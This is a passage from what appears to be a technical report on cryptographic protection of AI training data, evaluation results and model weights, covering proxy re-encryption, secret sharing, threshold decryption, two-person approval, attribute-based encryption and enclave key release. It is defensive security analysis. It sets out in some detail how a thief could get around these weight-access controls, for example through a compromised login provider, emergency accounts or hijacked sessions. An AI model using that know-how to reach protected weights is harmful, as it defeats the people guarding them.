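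The scheme also gives the proxy more power than the owner meant to grant. The proxy can use its key in reverse, because the inverse of 6 modulo 11 is 2, and raising the recipient's ciphertexts to the power 2 turns them into ciphertexts for the owner. An owner who gets the re-encryption key can compute the recipient's secret, since 3 × 6 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The proxy can also combine keys to give access that the owner never agreed to. Suppose the recipient separately allows a colleague with the secret 5 to read their data, so that the proxy also has the key 5/7 = 7. Multiplying 6 by 7 gives 42, which is 9 modulo 11, and this is the key 5/3 that converts the owner's ciphertexts for the colleague.

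The inventors knew that the two sides had to trust each other, and they left open whether a secure one-way scheme existed. Ivan and Dodis later found some. In one, the owner splits a secret *s* into two numbers that add up to it, and gives one to the proxy and the other to the recipient. The recipient then has to store an extra secret for each owner who grants access. The proxy and recipient can also still recover *s* by adding their numbers together.

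### A scheme that works in one direction

Ateniese, Fu and colleagues, in *Improved Proxy Re-Encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage* (2005), solved several of these problems with a pairing, also called a bilinear map. A pairing *e* takes two elements of one group of numbers and returns an element of a second group. Its defining property is

*e(g^x, g^y)* = *Z^(xy)*, where *Z* = *e(g, g)*.

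Someone who has *g^x* and *g^y* can thus multiply the hidden exponents *x* and *y* without knowing either. They can do so only once, because the result is in the second group and the pairing accepts only elements of the first.

In the simplest of the paper's pairing-based schemes, the owner again has the secret *a* and public key *g^a*, and the recipient *b* and *g^b*. A sender who wants to let the owner delegate access picks a random *k* and computes (*g^(ak)*, *m·Z^k*). The owner makes the re-encryption key by raising the recipient's public key to the power 1/*a*, which gives *g^(b/a)*. The proxy pairs this with the first part of the ciphertext:

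*e(g^(ak), g^(b/a))* = *Z^(ak·b/a)* = *Z^(bk)*.

The proxy sends (*Z^(bk)*, *m·Z^k*) to the recipient, who raises the first part to the power 1/*b* to get *Z^k*, then divides the second part by *Z^k* to recover *m*.

Re-encryption works in only one direction here because of the form of the proxy's key. In the 1998 scheme, the proxy has the number *b*/*a*, which anyone can invert. Here it has *g^(b/a)*, which hides that number in the exponent. Converting in the other direction would require *g^(a/b)*, and nobody knows a practical way to compute that from *g^(b/a)*. For much the same reason, the proxy can't combine two re-encryption keys into another. The owner needs only the recipient's public key to grant access, whereas computing *b*/*a* in the 1998 scheme requires both parties' secret keys.

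Collusion is less damaging than before, but it still does a lot of harm. A thief with the recipient's secret *b* and the re-encryption key can compute

*(g^(b/a))^(1/b)* = *g^(1/a)*.

This does not reveal *a*, which is again hidden in an exponent. But the thief can pair *g^(1/a)* with the first part of any ciphertext of the form (*g^(ak)*, *m·Z^k*), get *Z^k*, and read the message. The thief can therefore read every ciphertext that the owner could have delegated, including future ones and those the proxy never converted. The thief could also sell *g^(1/a)* without revealing the recipient's key. Ateniese and colleagues knew of no scheme that prevented recipients and proxies from passing on access in this way, and considered finding one the main open problem in the field.

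A thief who holds *g^(1/a)* still cannot sign as the owner or do anything else that requires *a* itself. The thief also cannot read data that the sender made private to the owner by computing (*Z^(ak)*, *m·Z^k*) instead, because the first part of that ciphertext is already in the second group and cannot be paired with *g^(1/a)*.

The security of this scheme depends on a mathematical assumption that few people had studied, so the paper also gives a version with more standard assumptions. In that version, each user has two secrets, and the re-encryption key *g^(a₁b₂)* combines the owner's first secret with the recipient's second. If the proxy and the recipient collude, they can recover *g^(a₁)*, with much the same consequences as in the first scheme.

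For both generations of scheme, the table shows what a thief can read who has also copied the owner's ciphertexts.

| The thief has | 1998 scheme | 2005 pairing schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's private key | Data already converted for the recipient, if the thief can copy them | The same |
| Recipient's private key and login to the proxy | Also whatever the proxy agrees to convert | The same |
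| Re-encryption key | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recipient's private key and re-encryption key | Everything encrypted to the owner, plus the owner's private key | Everything the owner could have delegated |
| Owner's private key | Everything encrypted to the owner | The same |

A thief who breaks into a recipient's computer will probably find both the private key and the login. Protection then depends heavily on the proxy, which can refuse requests outside the recipient's project, log each conversion, and stop converting once someone reports the theft. A thief who also has the re-encryption key can do the conversions elsewhere, bypassing these controls.

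Proxy re-encryption improves most on a key management service when a thief controls the server. A thief who controls a key management service can add a new name to its policy, but one who controls the proxy cannot create a re-encryption key for a new recipient, because that requires the owner's private key. The owner can keep that key offline and use it only to add recipients. An outside thief therefore has to compromise both the proxy and a recipient, while a dishonest recipient only has to compromise the proxy.

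### A file system with a proxy

Ateniese and colleagues also built what they believed to be the first working implementation of proxy re-encryption. They started from Chefs, a file system for distributing encrypted files through untrusted servers. Chefs uses envelope encryption and stores each wrapped 128-bit data key in a "lockbox" beside the data.

In this version, the content owner encrypts the lockboxes to a master public key and keeps the matching private key offline. A user's machine downloads the encrypted data and sends the lockbox to an access control server, which acts as the proxy. If the server has a re-encryption key for that user, it converts the lockbox and sends it back. The user's machine then opens the lockbox with the user's private key and decrypts the data. The server handles no bulk data, and someone who copies everything on it cannot open any of the lockboxes.

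The researchers tested the scheme with a client and a server in different cities, connected at 7 megabits per second with a round trip of 13 milliseconds (ms). They used the version with two secrets per user. On the client machine, a conversion took 21.7 ms and the recipient's decryption took 3.4 ms.

The slowdown depended mainly on how many keys the files used. Reading 1,000 files of 1 KB each took about 44 seconds longer than with ordinary Chefs when each file had its own key, and about 87 seconds longer when each block did. Small files are the worst case, since each needs a conversion for very little data. Reading a single 40 MB file under one key required only two conversions, and the researchers could not detect any slowdown. Giving each 8 KB block of that file its own key required 5,124 conversions, which they considered too slow to be practical. Compiling a large program from about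 300 source files took hardly any longer, whether each file or each block had its own key.

The paper's explanation of the 44 seconds is a little shaky. It attributes 39 of them to network delay, conversion and decryption, but that total uses the client's conversion time of 21.7 ms. The conversions ran on the server, which needed only 9 ms according to a figure elsewhere in the paper. With that figure, the known delays add up to about 26 seconds, which leaves 18 unexplained instead of 5. The conclusion that large files add little time does not depend on this.

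Under load, the server handled about 100 conversions per second until around 1,000 requests were waiting, and its performance collapsed somewhere beyond 10,000. The test ran on a single Pentium 4 machine, so the proxy's speed is unlikely to be a problem for a modern developer, although the developer would also want larger, slower keys than the researchers used.

### Limiting what a re-encryption key converts

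An ordinary re-encryption key converts everything that people have encrypted to the owner in a form that allows delegation. If the owner wants a contractor to read only one of fifty datasets, the owner has to rely on the proxy, rather than the cryptography, to block access to the other 49. A contractor who gets the proxy's re-encryption key can read all fifty.

A proxy may convert files without authorisation even when the recipient asks only for permitted ones. Lee (2017), in *Improved Security Notions for Proxy Re-Encryption to Enforce Access Control*, argues that the usual security definitions do not deal adequately with this. A scheme can meet them and still leave the proxy entirely free to choose which files to convert.

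The simplest answer is to use several owner's keys. Ateniese and colleagues suggest a separate master key for each set of files, such as one per department, with all departments sharing a proxy. Different people can keep the private keys. Collusion then exposes one set of files. However, there are more keys to guard, and more re-encryption keys to create when a recipient needs several sets.

In conditional proxy re-encryption, the sender attaches a condition to the ciphertext, such as a project name, and a re-encryption key works only on ciphertexts with the matching condition. *Full-Authority Data Sharing Systems* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying each re-encryption key to particular ciphertexts, so that even a recipient and proxy working together could not open the rest. It also proposes deriving the keys of successive datasets from one another, so that an owner could grant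 access to a series of *k* datasets with a fixed number of conversions instead of *k*. The scheme combines AES with Kyber, a public-key method that NIST chose for its resistance to quantum computers. But the researchers withdrew the paper in October 2025, five months after posting it, and the public notice gives no reason. Its security proof is therefore not safe to rely on unless a corrected version appears.

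"Fine-grained" schemes would also limit what the recipient learns from a file, by revealing only a chosen function of its contents. This would suit evaluation results, because an outside reader could receive a model's average score without the transcripts. However, Cohen, Cousins and colleagues found in *HRA-Secure Homomorphic Lattice-Based Proxy Re-Encryption with Tight Security* (2025) that the existing proposals had no implementation and no practical choice of parameters.

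Time-limited keys narrow access by date. In the version that Ateniese and colleagues give, a trusted server broadcasts a new random value *h* for each period, say a month, and senders use *Z* = *e(g, h)* for that month. The owner has two secrets, *a* and *s*, and the recipient picks a new secret *t* each month. A sender encrypts *m* as (*g^(ak)*, *m·Z^(sk)*), and the month's re-encryption key is *h^(st/a)*. The proxy computes

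*e(g^(ak), h^(st/a))* = *Z^(stk)*,

and the recipient raises this to the power 1/*t* to get *Z^(sk)* and read the message. A proxy and recipient who collude in March get *h^(s/a)* for March's value of *h*. That opens all of March's delegable data but none of April's.

A March key opens files encrypted in March, even ten years later. The method therefore suits a steady flow of new material, such as weekly evaluation results, better than a training set that the developer encrypts once and uses for a year. To limit access to the training set by month, the owner would have to encrypt its data keys again every month. This is quick, but recipients could keep any data keys they had already opened.

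The owner can also divide the proxy's job among several servers. In a design by Jakobsson from the late 1990s, each server has a share of the re-encryption key, and the owner's key is safe as long as some of the servers are uncompromised. Umbral, a later scheme from the company NuCypher, lets the owner choose how many servers must take part, for example three out of five. Each produces its own converted fragment, and the recipient combines them. A thief with a recipient's private key then has to break into three servers to gain the equivalent of the whole re-encryption key. The division adds very little protection if the same administrator's password opens all five servers, and none against a thief who sends them requests with the recipient's login.

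### Cohen's objection

Cryptographers usually define security with a game. An attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one, and has to guess which. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. The usual version, security under chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), lets the attacker obtain encryptions of any other messages.

In the CPA game for proxy re-encryption, the attacker can also control some of the users and ask for conversions, but never sees a ciphertext that the proxy has converted from an honest owner to a user the attacker controls. Otherwise, the attacker could simply have the test ciphertext converted and read it. But this rule also excludes a very ordinary situation, in which a recipient receives a file that the owner meant to share and then tries to learn more than the file contains.

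*What about Bob?* (Cohen, 2017) showed that, because of this omission, a scheme can satisfy the CPA definition even if a recipient learns the owner's private key from a single, properly converted ciphertext. In one deliberately bad scheme, the "re-encryption key" is the owner's private key encrypted to the recipient. The proxy attaches it to every ciphertext it passes on, so the recipient can decrypt the attachment and obtain the owner's private key. The scheme still passes the CPA test, provided the underlying encryption stays secure when the messages are keys, because the attacker in the game never receives one of these attachments from an honest owner. This is essentially the arrangement that Blaze and colleagues rejected in 1998 as a poor substitute for their own.

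Cohen proposed a stronger definition, security under honest re-encryption attacks (HRA). It also lets the attacker see ciphertexts converted from honest owners to users the attacker controls, except for the test ciphertext and anything the proxy has derived from it. "Honest" refers to the ciphertexts, which must come from the normal encryption procedure, so the definition does not cover an attacker who submits deliberately malformed ones. An older and stronger definition, security under chosen-ciphertext attack, covers that threat.

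A scheme with CPA security also has HRA security if someone could produce convincing imitations of its converted ciphertexts without the owner's private key, because the real ones then reveal nothing useful about that key to the recipient. Cohen found that two existing schemes already met the HRA standard and that another had the weakness he described.

The weakness turned out to affect a family of practical schemes. Lattice-based encryption, the basis of the only proxy re-encryption schemes that resist quantum computers, hides messages by adding small random errors. In the early lattice schemes, a converted ciphertext still contains traces of the original error. A recipient can extract these traces and, with enough equations, solve for the owner's private key. Noise flooding fixes this by adding a much larger random error during conversion to mask the traces.

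Cohen and colleagues worked out how much noise is enough and tested the result on an ordinary desktop, with a single conversion per ciphertext and an AES key as the message. A conversion took 0.19 ms with CPA security and 2.04 ms with HRA security. The converted ciphertext grew from 17 KB to 65 KB. Their code is available in OpenFHE, an open-source encryption library. They also describe an attack on a 2019 scheme whose designers had claimed HRA security without noise flooding, so claims of HRA security are not always reliable.

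HRA security has been called today's standard for proxy re-encryption, but not everyone has adopted it. *Privacy-Preserving Patient Identity Management Framework for Secure Healthcare Access* (2026), a design for health records, assumes a pairing scheme modelled on the one from 2005 and requires only CPA security. The design may still be secure, because a scheme can be safer than the definition its designers cite. But a developer choosing a scheme should ask for a proof of HRA security or something stronger, because the CPA definition leaves out exactly the position of a thief who has stolen a recipient's key.

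### Sharing 5,000 shards

Suppose the imaginary developer stores its training set as 5,000 encrypted shards with an outside storage company, and wants to give a contractor access to all of them. The developer encrypts each shard's data key to the owner's public key and stores the result beside the shard. To grant access, the owner makes one re-encryption key for the contractor and sends it to the proxy. The proxy then converts the 5,000 encrypted data keys without changing the 500 TB of encrypted shards.

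At 2 ms each, the conversions take about ten seconds on one processor core. The converted keys, at 65 KB each, total 325 MB, which is about 2,000 times the size of the data keys but less than a hundredth the size of one shard. Even the 2005 file server, at 100 conversions per second, would have finished in under a minute.

If the developer instead re-encrypted the shards themselves for the contractor, 500 TB would take about 14 hours at 10 GB per second. The developer would have to repeat the work, and store another 500 TB, for each new recipient. Applying proxy re-encryption directly to the data would need even more storage. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, the ciphertext with HRA security was at least 32 times as large as the message, which would turn 500 TB into at least 16,000 TB.

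Conversion time still depends on the number of data keys. If each of the training set's 122 billion 4 KiB blocks had its own key, the conversions would take one processor core nearly eight years. Cohen and colleagues chose enough noise flooding to cover 262,144 conversions, and converting all 5,000 keys for 52 recipients would use almost all of them. The guarantee weakens gradually beyond that point, so a developer with more recipients would choose larger parameters.

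A contractor may need only ten shards. If one owner's key covers the whole training set, a thief who steals the contractor's private key and the re-encryption key can read all 500 TB. If the developer divides the set into 50 groups of 100 shards, gives each group its own owner's key, and the ten shards are in one group, the same theft exposes 10 TB. A thief with only the contractor's private key and login gets the ten shards (1 TB) if the proxy enforces the ten-shard limit. This protection is no better than that of a key management service with equally narrow permissions. Deleting the re-encryption key, like revoking a login, stops only later conversions.

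Proxy re-encryption is also more exposed to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks than a key management service that wraps data keys with AES. The 1998 and 2005 schemes protect data keys with public-key encryption that a large quantum computer could break, so a thief who copies the shards and their encrypted keys today might eventually read the shards without breaking into anything else. A lattice-based scheme is safer for data that must stay secret for decades.

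### Which AI assets it suits

Proxy re-encryption is best suited to shared datasets. They are large, several organisations may need them, and they often sit on storage the developer does not control. Their readers change over time, and the owner can add a new reader without handling the data or sharing a private key.

Proxy re-encryption also suits evaluation results that have to be shared between organisations, such as a developer and outside testers. Converting a 50 MB file takes very little computation. The method would have reduced the danger from a flaw like the one in METR's transcript viewer. If the database had contained only ciphertext and the server only re-encryption keys, the bug would have exposed nothing readable. But the server could not have searched the transcripts for users, because it could not have read them. A thief who gets into a tester's computer can also still read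 every result the tester has opened.

Proxy re-encryption is poorly suited to protecting model weights while the model is running. A proxy could deliver the data key for the weights to a server, but a thief who controls the server could still copy the readable weights from its memory or take its private key. Keys are also harder to manage across several thousand servers. If each server is a separate recipient, someone has to bring out the owner's offline key whenever the developer adds one, but if they all share one recipient's key, a thief can steal it from any of them. The method is more useful for storing weights or moving them between sites, when no machine needs to read them.

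The scheme by Cohen and colleagues allows some computation on encrypted data, but they chose its parameters for passing on keys and assumed that nobody would compute on the results. Supporting even a few multiplications would require larger ciphertexts and keys, and running a large model takes an enormous number of multiplications.

Most proposals for using proxy re-encryption concern other fields, including email forwarding, health records and 5G networks. There appears to be no public account of a frontier AI developer using it, but this is weak evidence that none do, since developers publish little about how they manage their keys.

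## Splitting or restricting the power to decrypt

With both key management services and proxy re-encryption, a thief can still decrypt everything by stealing a single credential, either an owner's private key or an account that can edit a decryption policy. A developer can reduce this risk by dividing a key among several holders, requiring a second person to approve each use of it, or issuing keys that decrypt only certain data. The first two methods require more than one party to act, which is enforced by mathematics when the key is divided and by software when a second person must approve. A restricted key limits what a thief can decrypt with it, but one person can still use it alone.

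### Shamir's secret sharing

A developer that keeps a key in one place may lose it in a fire or a computer failure, while extra copies give thieves more places to find it. Encrypting the key under another key only moves the problem to the second key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solves this by dividing a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them determine it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. Cryptographers call this a threshold scheme, or *k*-of-*n* sharing. If any six of eleven scientists must be able to open the secret, Shamir's scheme gives each scientist one number to keep, whereas a cabinet with physical locks would need 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

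The simplest version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. To share the secret 7 among three people so that any two can recover it, calculating modulo 11:

1. The developer picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0.
2. The shares are *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and *f*(3) = 16, which is 5.
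3. Suppose the first and third people want the secret. Between their points the line changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps. The slope is therefore 3.
4. They go back one step from the first share and get 10 − 3 = 7.

A thief who steals only the first share knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. For each secret *s* from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits, 10 − *s*. The developer picked the slope at random, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. No amount of computing power changes this, which is a stronger guarantee than encryption offers. A real 256-bit key needs a prime larger than 2^256 instead of 11, and each share is then about as long as the key. To require three shares for recovery, the developer uses a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds use polynomials of higher degree.

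A 2-of-3 scheme survives the loss or theft of one share, and a 3-of-5 scheme survives the loss or theft of two. Requiring more shares makes theft harder but lets a smaller group block access by refusing or being unavailable. Shamir warned that this veto could paralyse an organisation. He also suggested giving senior people more shares, so that a company president with three could act alone in a scheme that requires three. This is a poor defence against theft, because the president's computer would then contain all the shares a thief needs.

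A thief might steal one share this year and another next year. The holders can keep those two shares from revealing the secret by adding a new random line that passes through 0 at *x* = 0. With the line 2*x*, they add 2, 4 and 6 to their shares, which become 1, 6 and 0. The secret is still 7, and nobody had to rebuild it. A thief who combines the old first share, 10, with the new second share, 6, gets 3 instead of 7. This works only if the holders erase their old shares, since any two old shares still give the secret.

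### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

Shamir's example was a machine for signing company cheques. It reads magnetic cards from three executives, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine holds no secret between cheques, so Shamir reasoned that it needs no protection against inspection. But a thief who has tampered with it gets the whole key the next time three executives use it. Any server that an AI developer uses to combine shares for decryption has the same weakness. A thief who controls the server can wait for the shares to be combined instead of stealing them. The machine that created and divided the key is another target.

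Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Each holder applies their share to the ciphertext and passes on only the result. NIST (2025) describes threshold schemes in general as distributing an operation, such as decryption, among parties who hold shares of its key.

This example reuses the small ElGamal numbers from proxy re-encryption (powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11). In standard ElGamal, the owner of a secret *s* publishes *h* = *g^s*. To encrypt a message *m*, a sender picks a random *r* and computes (*g^r*, *m·h^r*). The ower raises the first part to the power *s* to get the mask *h^r*, then divides the second part by it. In this example, *s* is 7, two servers have the shares 10 and 2, and the message is 3.

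| Step | Calculation | Result modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 2^7 = 128 | 13 |
| First part of ciphertext, with *r* = 5 | 2^5 = 32 | 9 |
| Mask | 13^5 | 4 |
| Second part of ciphertext | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| First server's contribution | 9^10 | 18 |
| Second server's contribution | 9^2 = 81 | 12 |
| Mask from both contributions | 18^2 / 12 = 27 | 4 |
| Message | 12 / 4 | 3 |

For the first two shares, the secret is twice the first minus the second: 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Squaring the first contribution and dividing by the second does the same calculation in the exponent. The machine that combines the contributions obtains the mask for this ciphertext only. With realistically large numbers, it can't compute either share.

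The servers can also create the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place. Each server picks a random line and sends every server, including itself, the line's value at that server's position. Each server then adds up the values it receives. The sum of the lines is another line, whose value at 0 is the key, and no server holds that value. Practical versions add checks to detect a server that sends inconsistent values.

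Threshold decryption protects the long-lived private key, but not the data key it outputs. A thief who controls a machine that reads the imaginary developer's training set gets one shard's data key from each decryption, and needs the servers to perform another for each of the other 4,999 shards. The weights may have only one data key, in which case a single decryption is enough to unlock all of them. As with threshold proxies, dividing the private key adds little if the servers share an administrator's password or accept the same login.

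The mathematics behind threshold decryption is decades old, but NIST is still gathering reference material on it. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) opened the formal process in January, and NIST scheduled 24 talks for the last of its three preview rounds, between 30 September and 13 October. A developer that adopts threshold decryption now therefore has to judge the available designs largely for itself.

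### Approval by two people

Under two-person approval, a system grants access only after one person requests it and another agrees. The complete key stays in one place, usually a key management service, and software counts the approvals. A thief who can change that software or edit the service's policy can therefore get access without either person. Changing software wouldn't help a thief who has one Shamir share, because the other shares needed to rebuild the key are stored elsewhere. But approval does let the second person see who is asking and why, the system can end the access after an hour, and replacing an approver takes one change to a list.

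Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* called two-party control "necessary" for securing advanced AI systems. In October 2024, the company published non-binding plans to replace lasting, high-privilege access to its weights with temporary access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, describes the system it went on to build. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Under ASL-3, any employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

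Anthropic says it aims to make the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. It does not claim that ASL-3 stops dishonest employees who work with the weights. The standard does not cover threats from "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, arguing that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk.

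The current policy is less specific. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections but warns that the specifics may change. The policy refers to "noteworthy security controls" without mentioning a two-party rule. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists approval by a second employee for access to weights and other sensitive resources. The policy commits the company either to keep to the practices in its risk reports or to report noteworthy changes. It therefore allows Anthropic to drop two-party control, but outsiders should hear about it if that happens.

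The rule also covers access to the weights, not use of the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of the company's most capable models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights.

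### Ways around the second approver

Anthropic (2026) leaves some details of its protections out of its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot judge how its system would handle several awkward cases that any developer using two-person approval faces.

Both approvers may log in through the same identity provider, a service that confirms employees' identities to the company's other systems. A thief who controls the provider can log in as both the requester and the approver, so one break-in produces two valid approvals. Physical security keys prevent this only if the approval system checks each key's signature itself and the thief cannot register new keys through the provider. If the system relies on the provider to confirm that an employee used a key, the thief can fake the confirmation.

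An approver may also approve a request without checking it. Suppose any one of 20 people can approve a request, and each has an independent 10% chance of accepting a plausible false one. A thief using a stolen employee account who can ask all 20 in turn has about an 88% chance of success (1 − 0.9^20). If the system instead picks one approver at random and locks the requester out after a refusal, the chance falls to 10%. Secret sharing has the same weakness when people contribute their shares to any request. Approvers will probably check more carefully if requests are rare and state exactly which files the person wants.

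If a thief is already on an employee's computer, the employee can make a genuine request, a colleague can rightly approve it, and the thief can then use the open session. Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy 450 GB in that time, less than a quarter of the imaginary developer's 2 TB of weights, but at 10 gigabits per second they could copy all of it in 27 minutes. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations. This stops a thief from using a stolen token on their own machine, but not necessarily from working through the employee's.

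Emergency "break glass" accounts usually bypass the approval rule, so a thief who steals the credential for one doesn't need a second approver. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its continuing tasks, without saying which controls had them. Shamir's scheme suits emergency credentials well. The developer can divide the credential into five shares, store them in separate safes and require three to rebuild it. Rebuilding it in one place is less dangerous if this happens perhaps once a year, on a computer with no network connection, and the developer replaces the credential afterwards.

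Automated jobs are harder to handle. A server that restarts overnight and has to load the weights can't wait for two people to approve the decryption, so developers usually give the job a login with standing permission to decrypt. Anthropic's description of its two-party system covers how employees get access but not how programs do. One answer is to have two people approve the job's code in advance and let only that code decrypt. This makes the job hard to alter, but a thief who steals its login may be able to use that login from another program. Threshold decryption works at any hour because servers can hold the key shares, but a server applies fixed rules and will approve a senseless request that meets them.

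### Attribute-based encryption

Attribute-based encryption (ABE) is public-key encryption that builds an access policy into the ciphertext. A central authority issues private keys that carry attributes, such as a team or a project. A key decrypts a file only if its attributes satisfy the file's policy. In a reverse version, the files carry attributes and the keys carry policies.

This kind of encryption suits evaluation results because they have many readers. For example, the imaginary developer could encrypt the data key for a set of results under the policy "evaluation team AND model X AND 2026".

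| Employee | Attributes in the employee's key | Can read the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Evaluation team, model X, 2026 | Yes |
| Bob | Evaluation team, model Y, 2026 | No |
| Carol | Training team, model X, 2026 | No |

A key management service could apply the same policy to a file's labels, but an administrator could edit that policy. With ABE, the storage server has no editable policy and no key to steal. However, nobody logs what Alice decrypts, and a thief who copies her key can use it on their own machine to decrypt every file whose policy her attributes satisfy. Most schemes also leave the policy readable, so file names and policies together might reveal that an unannounced model X exists.

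Bob and Carol have all three attributes between them. If the developer had simply made one key per attribute and encrypted the results in three layers, they could pool their keys and read everything, as could a thief who had robbed them both. ABE prevents this by tying all the parts of a person's key together with a random number unique to that person. In a scheme published by Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters in 2007, which uses the same kind of pairing as the 2005 proxy schemes, it works roughly as follows:

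1. The authority has a secret *α* and publishes *Z^α*. The sender picks a random *s* and masks the data key with *Z^(αs)*.
2. The sender splits *s* into three random numbers that add up to it, *s₁* + *s₂* + *s₃*, and ties one to each attribute in the policy.
3. Alice's key contains her own random number *t*, hidden in exponents. For each attribute she has, she can compute *Z^(ts₁)*, *Z^(ts₂)* or *Z^(ts₃)*. Multiplying all three gives *Z^(ts)*.
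4. Another part of her key lets her compute *Z^((α+t)s)*, which equals *Z^(αs)* × *Z^(ts)*. She divides by *Z^(ts)* and has the mask.

Bob, whose random number is *b*, can compute *Z^(bs₁)* and *Z^(bs₃)* but not *Z^(bs₂)*. For the attribute Bob lacks, Carol can compute only *Z^(cs₂)*, where *c* is her own random number. Multiplying these pieces does not give *Z^(bs)* or *Z^(cs)*, so neither Bob nor Carol can remove the extra factor in the last step. For a policy such as "any two of these five attributes", the sender divides *s* with Shamir's scheme instead of simple addition.

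The authority is the weak point because it can issue a key with any attributes. A thief who steals its master key can read every file, including old ones. A thief who takes over the account that requests keys for new employees could get the authority to issue a suitable key. The developer can keep the master key offline, or use a scheme with several authorities, in which one office certifies teams and another certifies projects. A thief who compromises one office then gains only the attributes that office controls.

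Revoking access is also difficult. If Alice leaves in March, or someone steals her key then, the key can still decrypt every new file with the same policy until the end of December. The authority can't remove an attribute from a copied key. Monthly attributes would cut this period to a month at most, but a team of 40 would then need 480 new keys a year instead of 40. The developer could also replace "evaluation team" with a new attribute, issue new keys to the other 39 members, and rewrap the data keys of existing files. Neither measure protects old results if the thief has already copied the ciphertext, because "2026" describes the file, not the date someone reads it.

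### Counting the thefts

The table applies to a thief who already has the ciphertext. The last column matters more than the middle one because a thief will choose the easiest route.

| Arrangement | Thefts needed by the expected route | A single theft that can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir sharing, 2 of 3 | Two shares | Control of the machine that rebuilds the key, while it does so |
| Threshold decryption, 2 of 3 | Two servers' shares | A login the servers accept, or control of a machine that receives data keys; either exposes only the data keys that the servers agree to decrypt |
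| Two-person approval | Two employees' accounts, with their physical keys | Control of the login provider, an emergency account, an automated job's login, or an account that can edit the policy |
| Attribute-based encryption | One key with matching attributes | The authority's master key, which opens every file |

A developer can combine these methods. For example, three servers could hold shares of the ABE master key and issue new keys jointly, after two people have approved each one. A thief would then have to break into two servers to get the master key. A thief who stole Alice's key could still read the results for model X, because Alice can read them without anyone else's help.

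## Secure enclaves: releasing keys only to approved code

A server has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model, however carefully the developer divides its keys. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would in principle avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for running AI models at scale. Unencrypted weights therefore remain in the server's memory while the model runs. The program that loads them also needs a login, which a thief could use from another program.

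A secure enclave hides its memory from the server's administrators and lets the KMS check which program is requesting a data key before releasing the key.

### What makes an enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, three defining properties:

- Hardware stops everything outside the enclave from reading its memory, including the kernel, the core of the operating system.
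- Debugging features such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside the enclave, so nobody can use them to watch or alter the running program.
- The enclave can produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that shows which code is running.

Hardware has to provide the isolation because an administrator could load code that disables a software barrier. An enclave can contain a single program or an entire virtual machine, depending on the technology.

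Several other protections resemble enclaves but lack some of these properties. A hardware security module also keeps secrets from administrators, but it only stores keys and performs a limited set of operations with them. It can unwrap a data key but can't run a large model, so it has to pass the key to another machine. An ordinary virtual machine can run a model, but the software that manages it, the hypervisor, can read its memory. An isolated network restricts who can connect to a server, but it doesn't stop an administrator inside the network from reading the server's memory, and it gives a KMS no way to check what code the server is running. The "Weight Enclave" in the SL5 Standard is a physically and electronically bounded zone of a facility, so it is closer to an isolated network than to a secure enclave.

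### How a key reaches the enclave

Attested key release combines an enclave with envelope encryption. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the imaginary developer would load its model as follows:

1. The developer builds the enclave program and computes its measurement. This is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The developer writes the approved measurement into the KMS policy.
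2. Ordinary software on the server starts the enclave and copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. The hardware measures the code that it loads.
3. The enclave generates a one-time key pair, *pk* and *sk*. The private key *sk* never leaves the enclave.
4. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurement and *pk*.
5. The enclave sends the document and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
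6. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with its policy. If they match, it unwraps the data key *k* and returns Enc(*pk*, *k*).
7. The enclave uses *sk* to recover *k*, then decrypts the weights in its isolated memory.

The enclave has no network connection, so these messages pass through software that the server's administrators control. An administrator who intercepts the reply gets only Enc(*pk*, *k*), which cannot be decrypted without *sk*. The administrator also cannot succeed by substituting a different public key, because the hardware's signature covers *pk*. If the administrator starts a modified program, its measurement differs from the approved one and the KMS refuses the request.

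Amazon's cloud supports this procedure for its Nitro enclaves. When a request includes an attestation document, AWS encrypts the response to the public key in that document and leaves the usual field for the readable data key empty. But the developer has to make attestation compulsory. AWS's *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS* explains that the policy can require a particular measurement, so that a request without a valid document fails. The security-tool maker Prowler warns that without that condition, any account with permission to decrypt can use the key. A thief with the program's login could then leave out the attestation and receive the data key in readable form. AWS's example policy requires both the right login and the right measurement.

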